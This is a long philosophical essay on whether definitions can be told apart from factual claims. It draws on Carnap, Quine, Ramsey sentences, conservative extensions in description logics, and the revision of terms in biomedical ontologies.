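Cyc, the common-sense knowledge base that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was not built on a split between definitions and facts. Its language is richer than first-order logic, so no program is guaranteed to find everything that follows from its contents, and its reasoner relies on many special-purpose methods. Its developers enter both rules about words and claims about the world as assertions, and group them by the context in which they hold. They can also mark whether an assertion allows exceptions, but this doesn't separate definitions from facts. "Birds can fly" allows exceptions, such as penguins. "No bachelor is married" allows none, but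 neither does "Nobody is in Paris and Tokyo at the same time", which few people would call a definition of "Paris".

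## Can a formal test tell a definition from a factual claim?

An author who labels her definitions can label them wrongly, and neither Krypton nor OWL would catch the mistake. Logicians do have a test for definitions, though, and in some languages a program can run it. The test relies only on what follows from what, so it stays outside Quine's circle of "synonymous", "necessary" and "analytic". It sets two conditions on a definition that adds a new word to a language:

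- Eliminability: for every sentence that contains the new word, some sentence in the old vocabulary is provably equivalent to it, given the definition.
- Conservativeness: every sentence in the old vocabulary that we can prove with the definition, we can also prove without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains the reasons for both conditions. A definition has to settle every use of the new word because we have nothing else to guide us in using it. And we shouldn't be able to learn anything new about the moon just by deciding what a word means. An addition that meets this second condition is called a conservative extension of the theory.

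The definitions of "strice" and "grison" fail the eliminability condition. Both definitions are true of the positive whole numbers if every number is both a strice and a grison, and also if no number is either, so no sentence of ordinary arithmetic can be equivalent to "6 is a strice". The definitions are still conservative, because we can always let the two words apply to nothing.

The conservativeness condition rules out defining "G" by saying that a number x is a G just in case x is greater than y and less than 10. If we put 0 for y, 5 is a G, and if we put 7 for y, it isn't. From that contradiction we can prove that 7 + 5 = 13.

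A definition can pass the test even if it uses the word it defines. Suppose we define "G" so that a number is a G just in case either it is 0 and at least one of 0 and 1 is a G, or it is 1 and neither 0 nor 1 is a G. If neither were a G, then 1 would be a G, a contradiction. So at least one of them is a G, the clause about 1 never applies, and the definition is equivalent to "A number is a G just in case it is 0".

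### Hearts and kidneys

We can try the test on Quine's hearts and kidneys. Suppose a zoologist has a theory that contains "vertebrate", "heart" and "kidney" but leaves open whether vertebrates with one organ always have the other. She adds a new word, "VH":

(19) A thing is a VH if and only if it is a vertebrate with a heart.

This meets the eliminability condition, because we can always replace "VH" with "vertebrate with a heart". It also meets the conservativeness condition:

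1. Let S be any sentence without "VH" that doesn't follow from the old theory.
2. Then there is an interpretation in which the old theory is true and S is false.
3. Neither the theory nor S contains "VH", so we can let "VH" apply to exactly the vertebrates with hearts without affecting either of them.
4. Now the theory and (19) are both true and S is still false, so S doesn't follow from them.

The zoologist then dissects many animals and adds another sentence:

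(20) A thing is a VH if and only if it is a vertebrate with a kidney.

Take any vertebrate with a heart. By (19) it is a VH, and by (20) it has a kidney. In the same way, any vertebrate with a kidney has a heart. So we can now prove

(21) The vertebrates with hearts are exactly the vertebrates with kidneys.

This sentence is entirely in the old vocabulary and didn't follow before, so the addition of (20) was not conservative.

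(19) looks like the definition and (20) like the factual claim only because the zoologist began with (19). If the zoologist had begun with (20), the same four steps would have shown that (20) is conservative, and adding (19) would then have produced (21). The test shows that the two sentences together make a factual claim, but not which of them is the definition. Searching for an explicit definition doesn't help either, because "VH" has at least two. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung and Knorr, 2025) describes this search problem, in which an explicit definition of a term is a formula without the term that the knowledge base proves to be equivalent to it.

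The test works less well on sentences of the form "All A are B". Suppose the old vocabulary contains "doctor", "child" and "rich" but not "pediatrician". We can add "All pediatricians are doctors", "All pediatricians are rich", or both, and prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, since "pediatrician" might apply to nobody. Neither sentence makes the word eliminable, because neither settles who is a pediatrician. The test therefore gives the same results for both sentences, although philosophers use the first to illustrate analytic sentences and the second to illustrate synthetic ones.

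### Carnap's division of a theory

Carnap's only postulate for "soluble" had been that its two rules hold if the factual claim they imply is true. He extended this idea to whole theories in a lecture in December 1959. Psillos (2000) published the lecture from the transcript in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*.

Physicists introduce terms such as "temperature" and "electromagnetic field" through laws that connect the terms with each other, and through rules such as the instructions for building and reading a thermometer, rather than by defining them in terms of what we can observe. Hempel thought this made it hopeless to look for the analytic part of a theory, since the same postulates give the terms their meaning and describe the world. Carnap responded by dividing the theory as a whole into an analytic part and a factual part, instead of sorting its individual postulates.

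He used a device that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had described in 1929. Write the theory as one long sentence, T. Replace each theoretical term with a variable, and put "there is something such that" in front for each variable. The result is the Ramsey sentence, R(T). According to R(T), there are things related to each other and to our observations as the theory describes, but R(T) doesn't name them. Carnap takes R(T) to be the factual content of the theory, and the following sentence, now known as the Carnap sentence, to be its analytic part:

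If R(T), then T.

He gives three results in support of this division.

1. R(T) and the Carnap sentence are together equivalent to T. T implies R(T), and it implies any "if" sentence that ends in T. In the other direction, T follows at once from R(T) and "If R(T), then T".
2. R(T) implies the same observational sentences as T. Van Benthem (1982), in *The Logical Study of Science*, calls the reason a "simple logical observation": if a conclusion doesn't mention the theoretical terms, it follows from the mere existence of things that fit the theory.
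3. The Carnap sentence implies no observational sentences except logical truths. By result 2, it implies the same ones as its own Ramsey sentence, which amounts to "There are things that fit the theory if any things do". That is a logical truth. If some things fit, we can choose those, and if none do, any choice will do.

Result 3 means that the Carnap sentence always passes the conservativeness test. We can now apply the method to the zoologist's pair, treating "VH" as the theoretical term. The Ramsey sentence is "There is a class whose members are exactly the vertebrates with hearts and exactly the vertebrates with kidneys". Such a class exists just in case (21) is true, so the factual part is (21), as before. The analytic part is

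(22) If the vertebrates with hearts are exactly the vertebrates with kidneys, then they are exactly the VHs.

Swapping "hearts" and "kidneys" makes no difference to (22), so the method treats (19) and (20) alike and counts neither as analytic. If some fish had a heart and no kidney, (22) would be true whatever "VH" applied to, even if only to rocks. So (22) doesn't imply that VHs have hearts or that they are vertebrates.

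This result is odd because (19) alone would have been analytic. Its Ramsey sentence, "There is a class of exactly the vertebrates with hearts", is a logical truth, so its Carnap sentence is equivalent to (19). The zoologist's definition stops being analytic when she adds what she found by dissection. Carnap could avoid this by keeping her discovery out of T and recording it as (21), in observational terms, but he would first have to know that (19) is the definition.

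In the same lecture, Carnap also gave explicit definitions of theoretical terms, using an operator from the mathematician David Hilbert that picks an arbitrary member from any class that has members. "Temperature" and the other terms then stand for whatever the operator picks from the things that fit the theory. If *a* is the operator's pick from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, no fact or proof settles whether *a* is 1. Carnap thought this was just what science needed, since physicists can add postulates later that narrow the meaning. But the operator doesn't help with "VH". If (21) is true, only one class fits both sentences, and if it is false, no class does and "VH" could stand for anything.

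### Objections to the division

Hempel and Quine both called Carnap's method ingenious but kept objecting that scientists can revise either part of a theory. Psillos replies that this objection does not count against Carnap's view. As early as 1937, Carnap had allowed that any rule of a scientific language might be changed, and he drew the analytic/synthetic distinction only within one language at a time. In his last book, published in 1995, Quine still doubted that the distinction was significant for theoretical sentences in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Carnap.

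Other critics argue that the Carnap sentence may not be analytic. An online essay, *The Analyticity of Carnap Conditionals*, uses the theory "There is a glass of water in my kitchen", with "water" as the theoretical term. The Carnap sentence is then "If there is a glass of something in my kitchen, there is a glass of water in my kitchen". This is false if the only glass in my kitchen contains milk. Result 3 still holds, because no sentence without "water" logically contradicts the Carnap sentence. The milk example refutes it only with the added premise "Milk is not water", which is not part of the theory.

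Raatikainen (2011), in *On Carnap Sentences*, considers theories in which a theoretical term implies two observable properties. Our pediatricians fit this pattern if "pediatrician" is the theoretical term and "doctor" and "rich" are observational. Let T be "All pediatricians are doctors, and all pediatricians are rich". The Ramsey sentence is "There is a class whose members are all doctors and all rich", which is a logical truth because the empty class fits. The Carnap sentence is therefore equivalent to T, and Carnap's method makes it analytic that pediatricians are rich. Raatikainen argues that evidence can count against such a theory even though no observational sentence follows from it by logic. We might have good reason to believe that a certain woman is a pediatrician and then find out that she can't pay her rent. Such evidence shouldn't count against an analytic sentence unless its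 words have changed their meaning.

The pediatrician example also illustrates the worry that Ramsey sentences have too little content. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* traces this worry to a 1985 article by William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, who called it the Newman objection, after the mathematician Max Newman. It is often easy to find some class or relation with the required pattern, so the claim that one exists may have very little content, and in this example it has none.

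A defender of Carnap can answer these cases by putting more into T. If T includes the full definition of "pediatrician", its Ramsey sentence implies that all doctors who specialize in children are rich, which is a substantial claim about money. The essay on water accepts that the method looks right when the theory contains everything a person believes about water. This is a good reply, but it makes the analytic part of the theory depend on all those beliefs, including the plainly factual ones, and the kidney example shows that adding just one belief can change which sentences are analytic.

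### Deciding whether anything new follows

In first-order logic, no program can carry out the conservativeness test in every case. If S is a sentence in the old vocabulary, adding S is conservative exactly when S already follows from the theory. A program that decided conservativeness would therefore also decide whether a sentence follows from a theory, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

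Description logics are more promising because a program can decide whether any given subsumption follows. Conservativeness is harder to decide because it concerns every subsumption that can be written in the old vocabulary, and there are infinitely many. A program can check them one at a time, testing whether each follows with the addition and without it. If the addition yields a new subsumption, the program will eventually find one. If it doesn't, the search will run forever unless the program has a rule for when to stop.

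Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, survey what logicians have proved about such tests. In the basic language ALC, whose descriptions use "and", "or", "not", "has some" and "has only", it is decidable whether added statements have new consequences in the old vocabulary, but the worst cases take doubly exponential time. Brute-force search is a poor method partly because the shortest new consequence can be triple exponentially long, and 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) already has 78 digits when n is 3.

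Conservativeness is harder to decide when the language includes names for individuals, such as "Germany" in "a car made in Germany". *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) proves that if the old theory is in ALC and the addition uses such names, deciding takes at least triple exponential time in the worst case.

| Language | Worst case for deciding conservativeness |
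|---|---|
| EL, with at most one noncircular entry for each term | polynomial |
| ALC | doubly exponential |
| ALC with counting and inverse relations | doubly exponential |
| ALC, with names for individuals in the addition | at least triple exponential |
| ALC with counting, inverse relations and names | undecidable |

The language in the last row is part of SROIQ, where subsumption is decidable. So a program can always tell whether a given sentence follows, but no program can always tell whether an addition has any new consequences. The fast method in the first row doesn't cover the zoologist's pair, because "VH" would have two entries.

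The result can also depend on the logic in which we look for new consequences. Suppose a theory consists of "Every parent has a child", and we add a sentence with the new word "doctor":

(23) Every parent has a child who is a doctor and a child who is not.

It follows that every parent has at least two children. ALC can't express this sentence because it has no means of counting. Botoeva and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that such an addition is conservative in ALC but not in ALC with counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger condition that avoids this problem: every interpretation of the old language must allow an interpretation of the new word that makes the addition true. Sentence (23) fails this condition, whether or not the language includes counting, because in some interpretations a parent has only one child. But the condition is undecidable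 even in simple cases.

### Modules and forgetting

Ontology designers care about conservativeness mainly because they reuse each other's work. A group writing an ontology of research projects might import a medical ontology for its vocabulary and want to use the medical terms without accidentally changing what follows about them. It may also want only a small part of the medical ontology, called a module. Botoeva and colleagues describe a strict kind of module, where the omitted axioms imply only logical truths about the module's terms. Finding the smallest such module requires testing for conservativeness, so designers often use a faster approximation based on a property called locality.

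A common version of the method checks an axiom by replacing every term outside the chosen vocabulary with one that applies to nothing. If the result is a logical truth, the program leaves the axiom out. Otherwise it keeps the axiom, adds its terms to the vocabulary, and checks the remaining axioms again. Suppose the vocabulary contains "doctor" and "rich" but not "pediatrician". Then "All pediatricians are rich" becomes a sentence about the members of an empty class, which is true by logic, so the program leaves it out. It leaves out "All pediatricians are doctors" for the same reason.

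The method never loses a consequence in the chosen vocabulary, but it may keep unnecessary axioms. If the vocabulary contains "vertebrate" and "heart" but not "VH", definition (19) becomes "Nothing is a vertebrate with a heart". This is not a logical truth, so the program keeps the definition even though it is conservative.

Designers sometimes want to remove a term, for instance to publish a knowledge base without revealing anything about a confidential part of its vocabulary. This operation is called forgetting. Jung and Knorr explain that it usually means finding a theory that omits the term but keeps every consequence not containing it. By Carnap's result 2, the Ramsey sentence has this property. But it quantifies over classes and relations, so it is second-order, and a program has to find an equivalent without such quantifiers. For the zoologist's pair, the program would have to get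 from "There is a class whose members are exactly..." to (21). *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning* (2025) reports that this always succeeds when the theory contains only one-place predicates, as ours does if we treat "has a heart" as one predicate.

The test doesn't always work for relations. Suppose the postulates for "warmer than" put all things in a single order with no warmest and no coldest thing. They imply that there are at least two things, at least three, and so on without end. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) uses such an ordering to prove that no single first-order sentence that leaves out the relation can replace the theory. The Ramsey sentence, "There is a relation that orders all things in this way", can replace it, but only in second-order logic.

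### What the test depends on

Conservativeness is relative to a starting theory and a vocabulary. If the zoologist's theory had contained (21) from the beginning, (19) and (20) would both have been conservative, in either order. If the old vocabulary contains neither "pediatrician" nor "rich", we can add the definition of "pediatrician" together with "All pediatricians are rich" and prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, because "rich" could be interpreted as applying to everyone. If "rich" had been one of the old words, the same two sentences would have implied that all doctors who specialize in children are rich.

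Quine could accept the test on these terms. He accepted talk of postulates relative to someone's choice of them, and "proves nothing new in this vocabulary, given this theory" is relative in a similar way. The heart and kidney case even supports his view that factual content belongs to groups of sentences, since (21) follows from (19) and (20) together but not from either alone. Carnap can reply that we can still separate the group's factual content from the rest, since the Ramsey sentence expresses exactly that content. But the rest is (22), which nobody would have offered as a definition of "VH".

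## What happens to a knowledge base when a definition changes?

We can't use the conservativeness test to determine which of the zoologist's two sentences defines "VH". People who share an ontology still need to know which sentences are definitions, because ontologies change. When the maintainers edit an entry, users who have filed data under it need to know whether the edit changed what the term means or only what the maintainers believe about the things it names. If only the beliefs changed, the old records can stay where they are, but if the meaning changed, someone may have to go through them again.

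The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary of tens of thousands of terms that biologists use to record what genes do. It used to define apoptosis as programmed cell death in which enzymes called caspases dismantle the cell. The current definition describes the stages in which the cell shrinks and breaks up, and doesn't mention caspases. The entry kept its identification number, so records that biologists made under the old definition now fall under the new one. The maintainers may have come to think that a cell can die in this way without caspases, or they may have decided to use the word more widely, and the two definitions are consistent with either explanation.

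### Pizza Margherita

Neuhaus and Hastings (2022), in *Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation*, divide an ontology's content into meaning postulates and falsifiable knowledge. Their example comes from the Pizza Ontology, which teachers use to introduce OWL. The ontology contains (24), and Neuhaus and Hastings imagine adding (25).

(24) A pizza Margherita has a base with mozzarella and tomato toppings, and no other toppings.

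(25) Pizza Margherita is the most popular kind of pizza in Italy.

We could refute (25) by studying what Italian restaurants sell, but only after something like (24) has settled which pizzas to count. Neuhaus and Hastings therefore think that an ontology's first task is to establish a vocabulary, and that stating facts comes second. Sentence (24) reflects a choice by the developers, so strictly speaking it can't be false, though it can be a bad choice. Italians widely agree that a Margherita also has basil, so Italian restaurant owners might refuse to use the ontology, and customers of those who did might not get the pizza they wanted.

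Neuhaus and Hastings therefore hold that developers spend most of their time bringing about agreement, which the two thought no program available in 2022 could do. Agreement is often missing even in settled science. Biologists all accept that organisms consist of cells, for example, but use many different definitions of "cell".

Much of what ontology developers agree on is never written as a logical axiom. The Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a very general ontology that many others build on. Its 2.0 version in OWL has only 52 simple axioms, and users learn what its terms mean from a textbook, papers and notes in the file. ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals, has no axiom that distinguishes 1,3-diphenylpropane from 1,3-diphenyl-2-propanone, but a chemist can tell them apart by the molecular structures in the notes. A maintainer can therefore change what a term means by rewriting a note, and a program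 that compares the logical consequences of the two versions will find no difference.

Robert Arp, Barry Smith and Andrew Spear, who wrote the BFO textbook, think instead that an ontology should record the general results of science, and that an ontology for a disputed field is provisional until scientists settle the dispute. On this view, apoptosis is a kind of process in nature. If it can happen without caspases, the old definition was a mistake about that process, not merely an inconvenient choice of words.

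One argument for this realism is that it prevents people from confusing concepts with the things they denote. Sterner, Witteveen and Franz, in *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies*, illustrate this with an ontology that defines a gene as a concept biologists use to denote certain stretches of DNA, and a regulatory region as a piece of DNA. If the ontology also states that regulatory regions are parts of genes, pieces of DNA become parts of concepts. But realism doesn't suit every vocabulary. *What is an Ontology?* (2018) explains that a realist accepts the anatomy of zebrafish as a subject for an ontology but not the anatomy of unicorns. I think the two views are right about different terms. Only the way people use the word could count against (24), whereas biologists may well use "apoptosis" as Putnam thought we use "cat", for a kind of thing whose nature they can get wrong.

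People can also share data without agreeing on what words mean or what nature is like. Sterner and colleagues describe how taxonomists, who often disagree about the boundaries between groups of organisms, follow codes that govern how to apply names but not what the names mean. Taxonomists also include features in their definitions that help others identify new specimens. These two practices let biologists translate data between conflicting classifications.

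### Tagging the axioms

Barton, Fabry and Ethier asked in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies* (2024) how far a change in one term spreads. According to meaning holism, a change in the meaning of one term changes the meanings of all the others. If that were true, adding a new infection to an ontology of infectious diseases would change the meaning of "disease" in the medical ontology it builds on, and even the meanings of the terms in BFO.

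Barton and colleagues suggest that ontology authors tag each axiom as analytic or synthetic. An author could tag the definition of a VH as a vertebrate with a heart as analytic, and the statement that the VHs are exactly the vertebrates with kidneys as synthetic. Suppose a zoologist then finds a vertebrate with a kidney but no heart. Under these tags, the animal isn't a VH, so she should revise the statement about kidneys. If the author had swapped the tags, the animal would be a VH. A synthetic axiom is therefore only a rule of thumb for classifying things. Barton and colleagues know of no ontology that uses such tags.

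The OntoSpec method, which appears in *Integration of the DOLCE top-level ontology into the OntoSpec methodology*, had already made a similar distinction between essential properties, which things of a type have in every possible world, and contingent ones. This is a test of necessity, so it would plausibly make being H2O part of the basic meaning of "water", although chemists had to discover it. Barton and colleagues avoid that result by leaving the tag entirely to the author.

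They then define a term's meaning as the set of necessary conditions for it that follow from the analytic axioms. Suppose an ontology contains one analytic axiom, "Squirrels are animals", and an author adds another. The table compares this definition with a broader one that also counts sufficient conditions.

| Added axiom | Does "squirrel" change on the broader definition? | Does it change if only necessary conditions count? |
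|---|---|---|
| Koalas are animals | no | no |
| Black squirrels are squirrels | yes | no |
| Animals are living things | yes | yes |
| No squirrel is a building | yes | yes |

The axiom about koalas doesn't let us infer anything new about squirrels, so Barton and colleagues conclude that meaning holism is false of such ontologies. The axiom that black squirrels are squirrels gives a sufficient condition for being a squirrel, so it affects the meaning of "squirrel" only under the broader definition. Barton and colleagues prefer the narrower definition because large ontologies constantly gain new subclasses, and the meanings of the general terms at the top should not change each time. Their 2025 summary, *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies (Extended Abstract)*, keeps only the narrower definition.

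Changing one term can still change the meaning of others in ways that an author may not expect. Adding "No squirrel is a building" also changes the meaning of "building", because the statement is equivalent to "No building is a squirrel". If every pet in an animal shelter's ontology is a cat or a dog, and the author adds that cats and dogs are mammals, being a mammal becomes a condition of being a pet. A general term can also depend on a narrower one. If every parent is a person and every person has a parent, the meaning of "person" depends on that of "parent".

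Circular definitions cause a different problem. Suppose an ontology defines a chair as a thing with a chair function, and a chair function as a function that belongs to a chair. Both definitions remain true if "chair" refers to tables and "chair function" to the function of a table, so two users can accept the same axioms and still be talking about different things. Notes in ordinary language make this less likely, but Barton and colleagues don't think they rule it out.

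Barton and colleagues' definition of meaning needs some repair. It excludes tautologies from the meaning of a term, along with anything that the ontology makes equivalent to a tautology. Taken literally, the second exclusion leaves nothing, because the axioms make all their consequences true, and so equivalent to a tautology. But without it, the axiom about koalas changes the meaning of "squirrel". It implies that no squirrel has ever seen a koala that wasn't an animal, which didn't follow before and isn't a tautology. Ignoring conditions that everything meets, squirrel or not, would probably give the result Barton and colleagues want.

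Barton and colleagues advise authors to introduce a new term rather than change the analytic conditions of one that other people wrote or may already be using. They also plan to version terms individually. An ontology could store each term with its formal and ordinary-language statements, and record the tag in each statement. The term would then get a new version number only when its meaning changed.

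Terms in an ontology usually have a code as well as a label, which helps with cases like Putnam's robot cats. Barton and colleagues imagine a term C_001 with the label "cat", defined as an animal that meows. If we discovered that the creatures in our houses are robots, we could keep that definition, conclude that C_001 applies to nothing on Earth, and move the label to a new term, C_002, for robots that meow. "Tom is a cat" would stay in the file, and C_001 would keep its meaning.

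For those who reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, Barton and colleagues offer a substitute they call inferential role, which consists of the necessary conditions that follow from all the axioms, whatever their tags. They think it would be a good stand-in for meaning if most axioms are analytic, as Neuhaus and Hastings suggest. But the zoologist's discovery about kidneys would change the role of "VH" as much as a new definition would, so a user who saw the change still wouldn't know whether to recheck old records.

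### Why definitions do not change like beliefs

Nebel studied changes of definition in systems descended from KL-ONE, where the TBox contains only terminology. *Reasoning and Revision in Hybrid Representation Systems* (Nebel, 1990) gives the example of a company that defines a small team as a team with fewer than six members and assigns advanced research only to small teams. If the managers later decide that a small team must have fewer than four members, their rule about research may still stand, but a team of five doing advanced research would now break it.

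Nebel found that the AGM theory of belief revision doesn't fit changes to definitions. AGM deals with new sentences that contradict old ones, but definitions of the kind he considers never contradict each other, because a term defined by conditions that nothing can meet simply applies to nothing.

The theory also has a problem when we want to remove a consequence. Suppose a TBox defines a bachelor as a man with no spouse, and an eligible bachelor as a man who has no spouse and is looking for one. It follows that eligible bachelors are bachelors. We could remove this consequence by withdrawing either definition. With no reason to prefer one, a cautious AGM reasoner would keep the weaker claim that at least one of the definitions holds, but a TBox cannot express that claim.

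Nebel thinks the deeper reason is that people use definitions to communicate. A new fact should never alter a definition, because a definition isn't wrong in the sense of failing to match the facts. When people disagree about a definition, they understand a word differently and need to reach a new agreement. His company example also counts against Hofmeister's suggestion that definitions are the beliefs a person would give up last. The managers might vote to redefine "small team" every year while remaining certain that a particular team has five members.

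Nebel therefore treats a definition as a list of parts and lets the user add or remove a part. The program then adjusts the ABox, with the new TBox held fixed. Removing a part can't cause a contradiction, since it only lets the term apply to more things, but adding one can. If the ABox contains the assertion that Team X is a small team with five members, the new limit contradicts it, and the ordinary methods of belief revision do apply in this case.

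The program has to keep the definitions as the user wrote them, because their consequences don't determine how changing one definition affects the others. Another TBox might define an eligible bachelor as a bachelor who is looking for a spouse. It has the same consequences as the first TBox, so Carnap's definition counts the same sentences as analytic in both. If the user then restricts "bachelor" to men over 30, eligible bachelors in the new TBox must be over 30 too. In the first, a man of 25 can still be an eligible bachelor, though he is no longer a bachelor.

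Even in the new TBox, this result depends on how the program treats names. Nebel assumes that "bachelor" stands for its current definition. A program could instead replace the word with its definition when the user enters it, so that later changes to the definition have no effect. He discovered by accident that an older version of NIKL could work this way.

### Is a tag just another heading?

Tagging each line looks like putting it under the heading "Semantical Rules", which Quine complained about. Only the author's decision explains why the sentence about hearts has the tag "analytic" and the one about kidneys doesn't, and Barton and colleagues themselves call this a "fiat decision". Someone who didn't already understand "analytic" would learn as much from a tag that read "K". If the author leaves and later maintainers treat both sentences the same way when editing, the tag will only record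 what the author once intended.

Nebel replies that Quine objected only to a sharp and permanent boundary between definitions and facts, so we need only be ready to change our terminology. This understates the objection, since Quine doubted that anyone could draw even a vague boundary in general.

A better answer is that the tag affects what people do. Two ontologies with the same axioms and opposite tags give different results for the vertebrate that has a kidney but no heart, whereas the label "K" doesn't tell anyone what to do. Nebel observes that a definition and an assertion can express the same knowledge until someone revises the knowledge base. A tag can record what an author would do on meeting a white raven, which Carnap's formal system didn't. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) read Carnap in this way, so that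 an intention to use words in a certain way justifies a meaning postulate. Their example is "No mammals live in water". Someone who adopts it as a postulate will deny that whales are mammals, while someone who merely believes it will give it up on learning about whales.

Quine could accept all this, as he could accept the conservativeness test, because it is relative to someone's choice. A tag makes a sentence analytic in one version of one ontology because its developers decided so, and a user checking old records needs to know that. The tag doesn't settle what the same words mean to people who had no part in the decision. The Pizza Ontology's developers can tag (24) as analytic, but their tag is no evidence of whether an Italian cook who always puts basil on a Margherita is following a rule of meaning or only a recipe.

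## Can evidence about speakers show which sentences are analytic?

To find out whether the Italian cook treats basil as part of what "Margherita" means, we would have to study the cook. White had looked for a criterion for deciding this about a tribe's word for "man" and found only a difference of degree. Carnap's *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955) describes a procedure that he thought any linguist could follow, and uses it to define "synonymous" and "analytic" for one speaker at one time.

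### Asking about cases that never occur

Carnap imagines a linguist who learns German by observing a man called Karl. She points to things and asks whether "Hund" applies to them. Karl's answers sort things into those he calls "Hund", those he doesn't, and those he can't decide about. Quine and White had no objection to this. But two linguists who agree about every animal on earth might still write different dictionary entries for another word:

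- Pferd: horse
- Pferd: horse or unicorn

Since there are no unicorns, no actual animal can be evidence for one entry over the other. Carnap takes Quine to think the linguists are therefore free to choose, and that neither linguist can be wrong. Carnap replies that the linguist should also ask about possible animals. She can point to a horse, tell Karl to imagine it with a horn in the middle of its forehead, and ask whether that would be a Pferd. A yes supports the second entry and a no supports the first. She doesn't have to pretend unicorns exist, because people discuss imaginary situations whenever they make plans or tell fairy tales.

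The German words "Einhorn" and "Kobold" mean "unicorn" and "goblin", and neither applies to anything. If the only evidence for a translation were the actual things a word applies to, a dictionary that swapped the two translations would be as good as the usual one. Carnap doubts that any linguist would accept the swapped dictionary.

Carnap counts a sentence as analytic for Karl if it holds in every possible case, including cases that Karl thinks the laws of nature exclude. So even if Karl is certain that all ravens are black, the linguist describes a white bird that is otherwise just like a raven and asks Karl what he would call it. Sometimes Karl won't know. He almost never hesitates over which living creatures are human, but a creature halfway between a man and a lion would puzzle him. Carnap concludes that Karl doesn't completely understand his own word "Mensch" ("human").

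The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the test requires us to know which cases are possible. If a case is possible whenever some interpretation of the words allows it, then a married bachelor is possible, and only logical truths are analytic. If a case is possible whenever Karl can imagine it, then "Space is not curved" may be analytic for him merely because he knows no physics. We want the cases that the meanings of the words allow, but the test was supposed to discover those meanings.

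Carnap has a partial answer. The linguist can describe a case and record the reply without mentioning possibility. This works well for the unicorn, because she and Karl already agree about horses and horns. It works less well if Karl says he can't make sense of curved space, since his bafflement could come from the meaning of "space" or from a firm belief about space.

### Reading a robot's words from its blueprint

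Nobody in 1955 knew enough about the brain to calculate what Karl would say, so Carnap also considered a robot whose blueprint the investigator has. She can calculate its answers from the blueprint, as an engineer can calculate a car's acceleration by studying the engine instead of driving the car. The robot has three inputs. Input A observes an object, input B reads a card with a description on it, and input C receives a predicate. The robot answers whether the predicate applies to the object or to anything that fits the description, or it abstains. The investigator can calculate what the robot would answer if a unicorn stood in front of it, although she can't put one there.

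The cards are needed for things that physics rules out. Suppose she wants to know whether one of the robot's words covers liquid iron at 60 degrees Fahrenheit. She can't calculate what would happen if the robot saw some. Her calculation relies on the law that iron is solid at that temperature, because without that law the robot's cogwheels would melt. Her supposition contradicts the law, and every answer follows from a contradiction. But a card with the words "liquid iron at 60 degrees" contradicts no law, so she can calculate what the robot would do after deducing what it can from the description.

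Carnap concludes that an investigator with a robot's blueprint may be able to determine the meaning of a predicate completely. This is plausible for his robot because the robot reasons only from the card it is given. Suppose we also give it a store of facts that includes "All ravens are black". When it reads a card describing a white bird that is otherwise like a raven, it will answer that the bird is not a raven, just as it would if "black" were in its definition of "raven". If the designers kept definitions and facts apart, as in Krypton, the blueprint shows which sentence produced the answer. If the robot has a single store and uses all of it for every question, the investigator can predict each answer and still not know which sentences are rules of meaning.

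She can't always predict the answers, either. Turing's halting result implies that no general method can determine from an arbitrary machine's design whether it will ever produce an answer.

### Quine's behavioral substitute

Quine answered Carnap in *Word and Object* (1960). He agreed that merely possible situations matter and that they distinguish "goblin" from "unicorn". But Carnap's linguist has to share a language with Karl before she can describe anything to him, and Quine wanted a method that works before they share one. His linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether he agrees or disagrees. The sentence's *stimulus meaning* consists of the patterns of sensory stimulation that would prompt agreement, together with those that would prompt disagreement.

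Stimulus meaning includes more than we would ordinarily call meaning. Suppose the local people know of a fly that lives near rabbits. A speaker who glimpses something in the grass and sees the fly above it will agree to "Gavagai?", while a visitor with the same view wouldn't agree to "Rabbit?". We could say that the speaker is using his knowledge of flies as well as the meaning of the word. Quine replies that we could equally say the word changed its meaning when people learned about the fly. He thinks even a complete history of how they learned it would not show which description is right.

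Quine calls a sentence stimulus-analytic for a person who, after every stimulation, would either agree to it or give no verdict. "No bachelor is married" is stimulus-analytic for nearly everyone, but so is "There have been black dogs". Quine admitted this and called his notion a "behavioristic ersatz". Carnap's test separates the two sentences, since Karl can say that the second would have been false if all dogs had been brown. Quine would also ask such questions when he could, but only as a quick way of estimating how Karl would respond to stimulation. No brief stimulation could show Karl that there had never been a black dog, so on Quine's approach there is no response that Karl's answer about brown dogs could help estimate.

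Quine also considered a seemingly stricter test, based on Grice and Strawson's repair of the verification theory. It counts two sentences as synonymous if, for every sentence S, adding "and S" to both gives conjunctions with the same stimulus meaning. Quine thought this was no stricter than comparing the two sentences directly. Müller, in *Does the Quine/Duhem Thesis Prevent us from Defining Analyticity?*, argues that it is stricter, and an example supports him. Suppose Ann has no idea how many stars there are. Whatever she observes, she neither assents to nor dissents from "The number of stars is even" or "The number of stars is odd", so the two have the same stimulus meaning for her. If we add "and the number of stars is even" to both, she still withholds judgment on the first but dissents from the second, because it is now a contradiction.

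(26) The lamp is on or the number of stars is even.

(27) The lamp is on or the number of stars is odd.

Ann agrees to both (26) and (27) when the lamp is on and has no verdict on either when it is off, so they have the same stimulus meaning for her. Now let S be (26). With the lamp off, she still has no verdict on "(26) and (26)", but she rejects "(27) and (26)", because the number can't be both odd and even. The new test therefore distinguishes sentences that are synonymous by Quine's comparison.

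It doesn't help with the dogs example, however. If Ann would agree to a sentence whatever happened, she agrees to "that sentence and S" exactly when she agrees to S. So all such sentences still count as synonymous for her.

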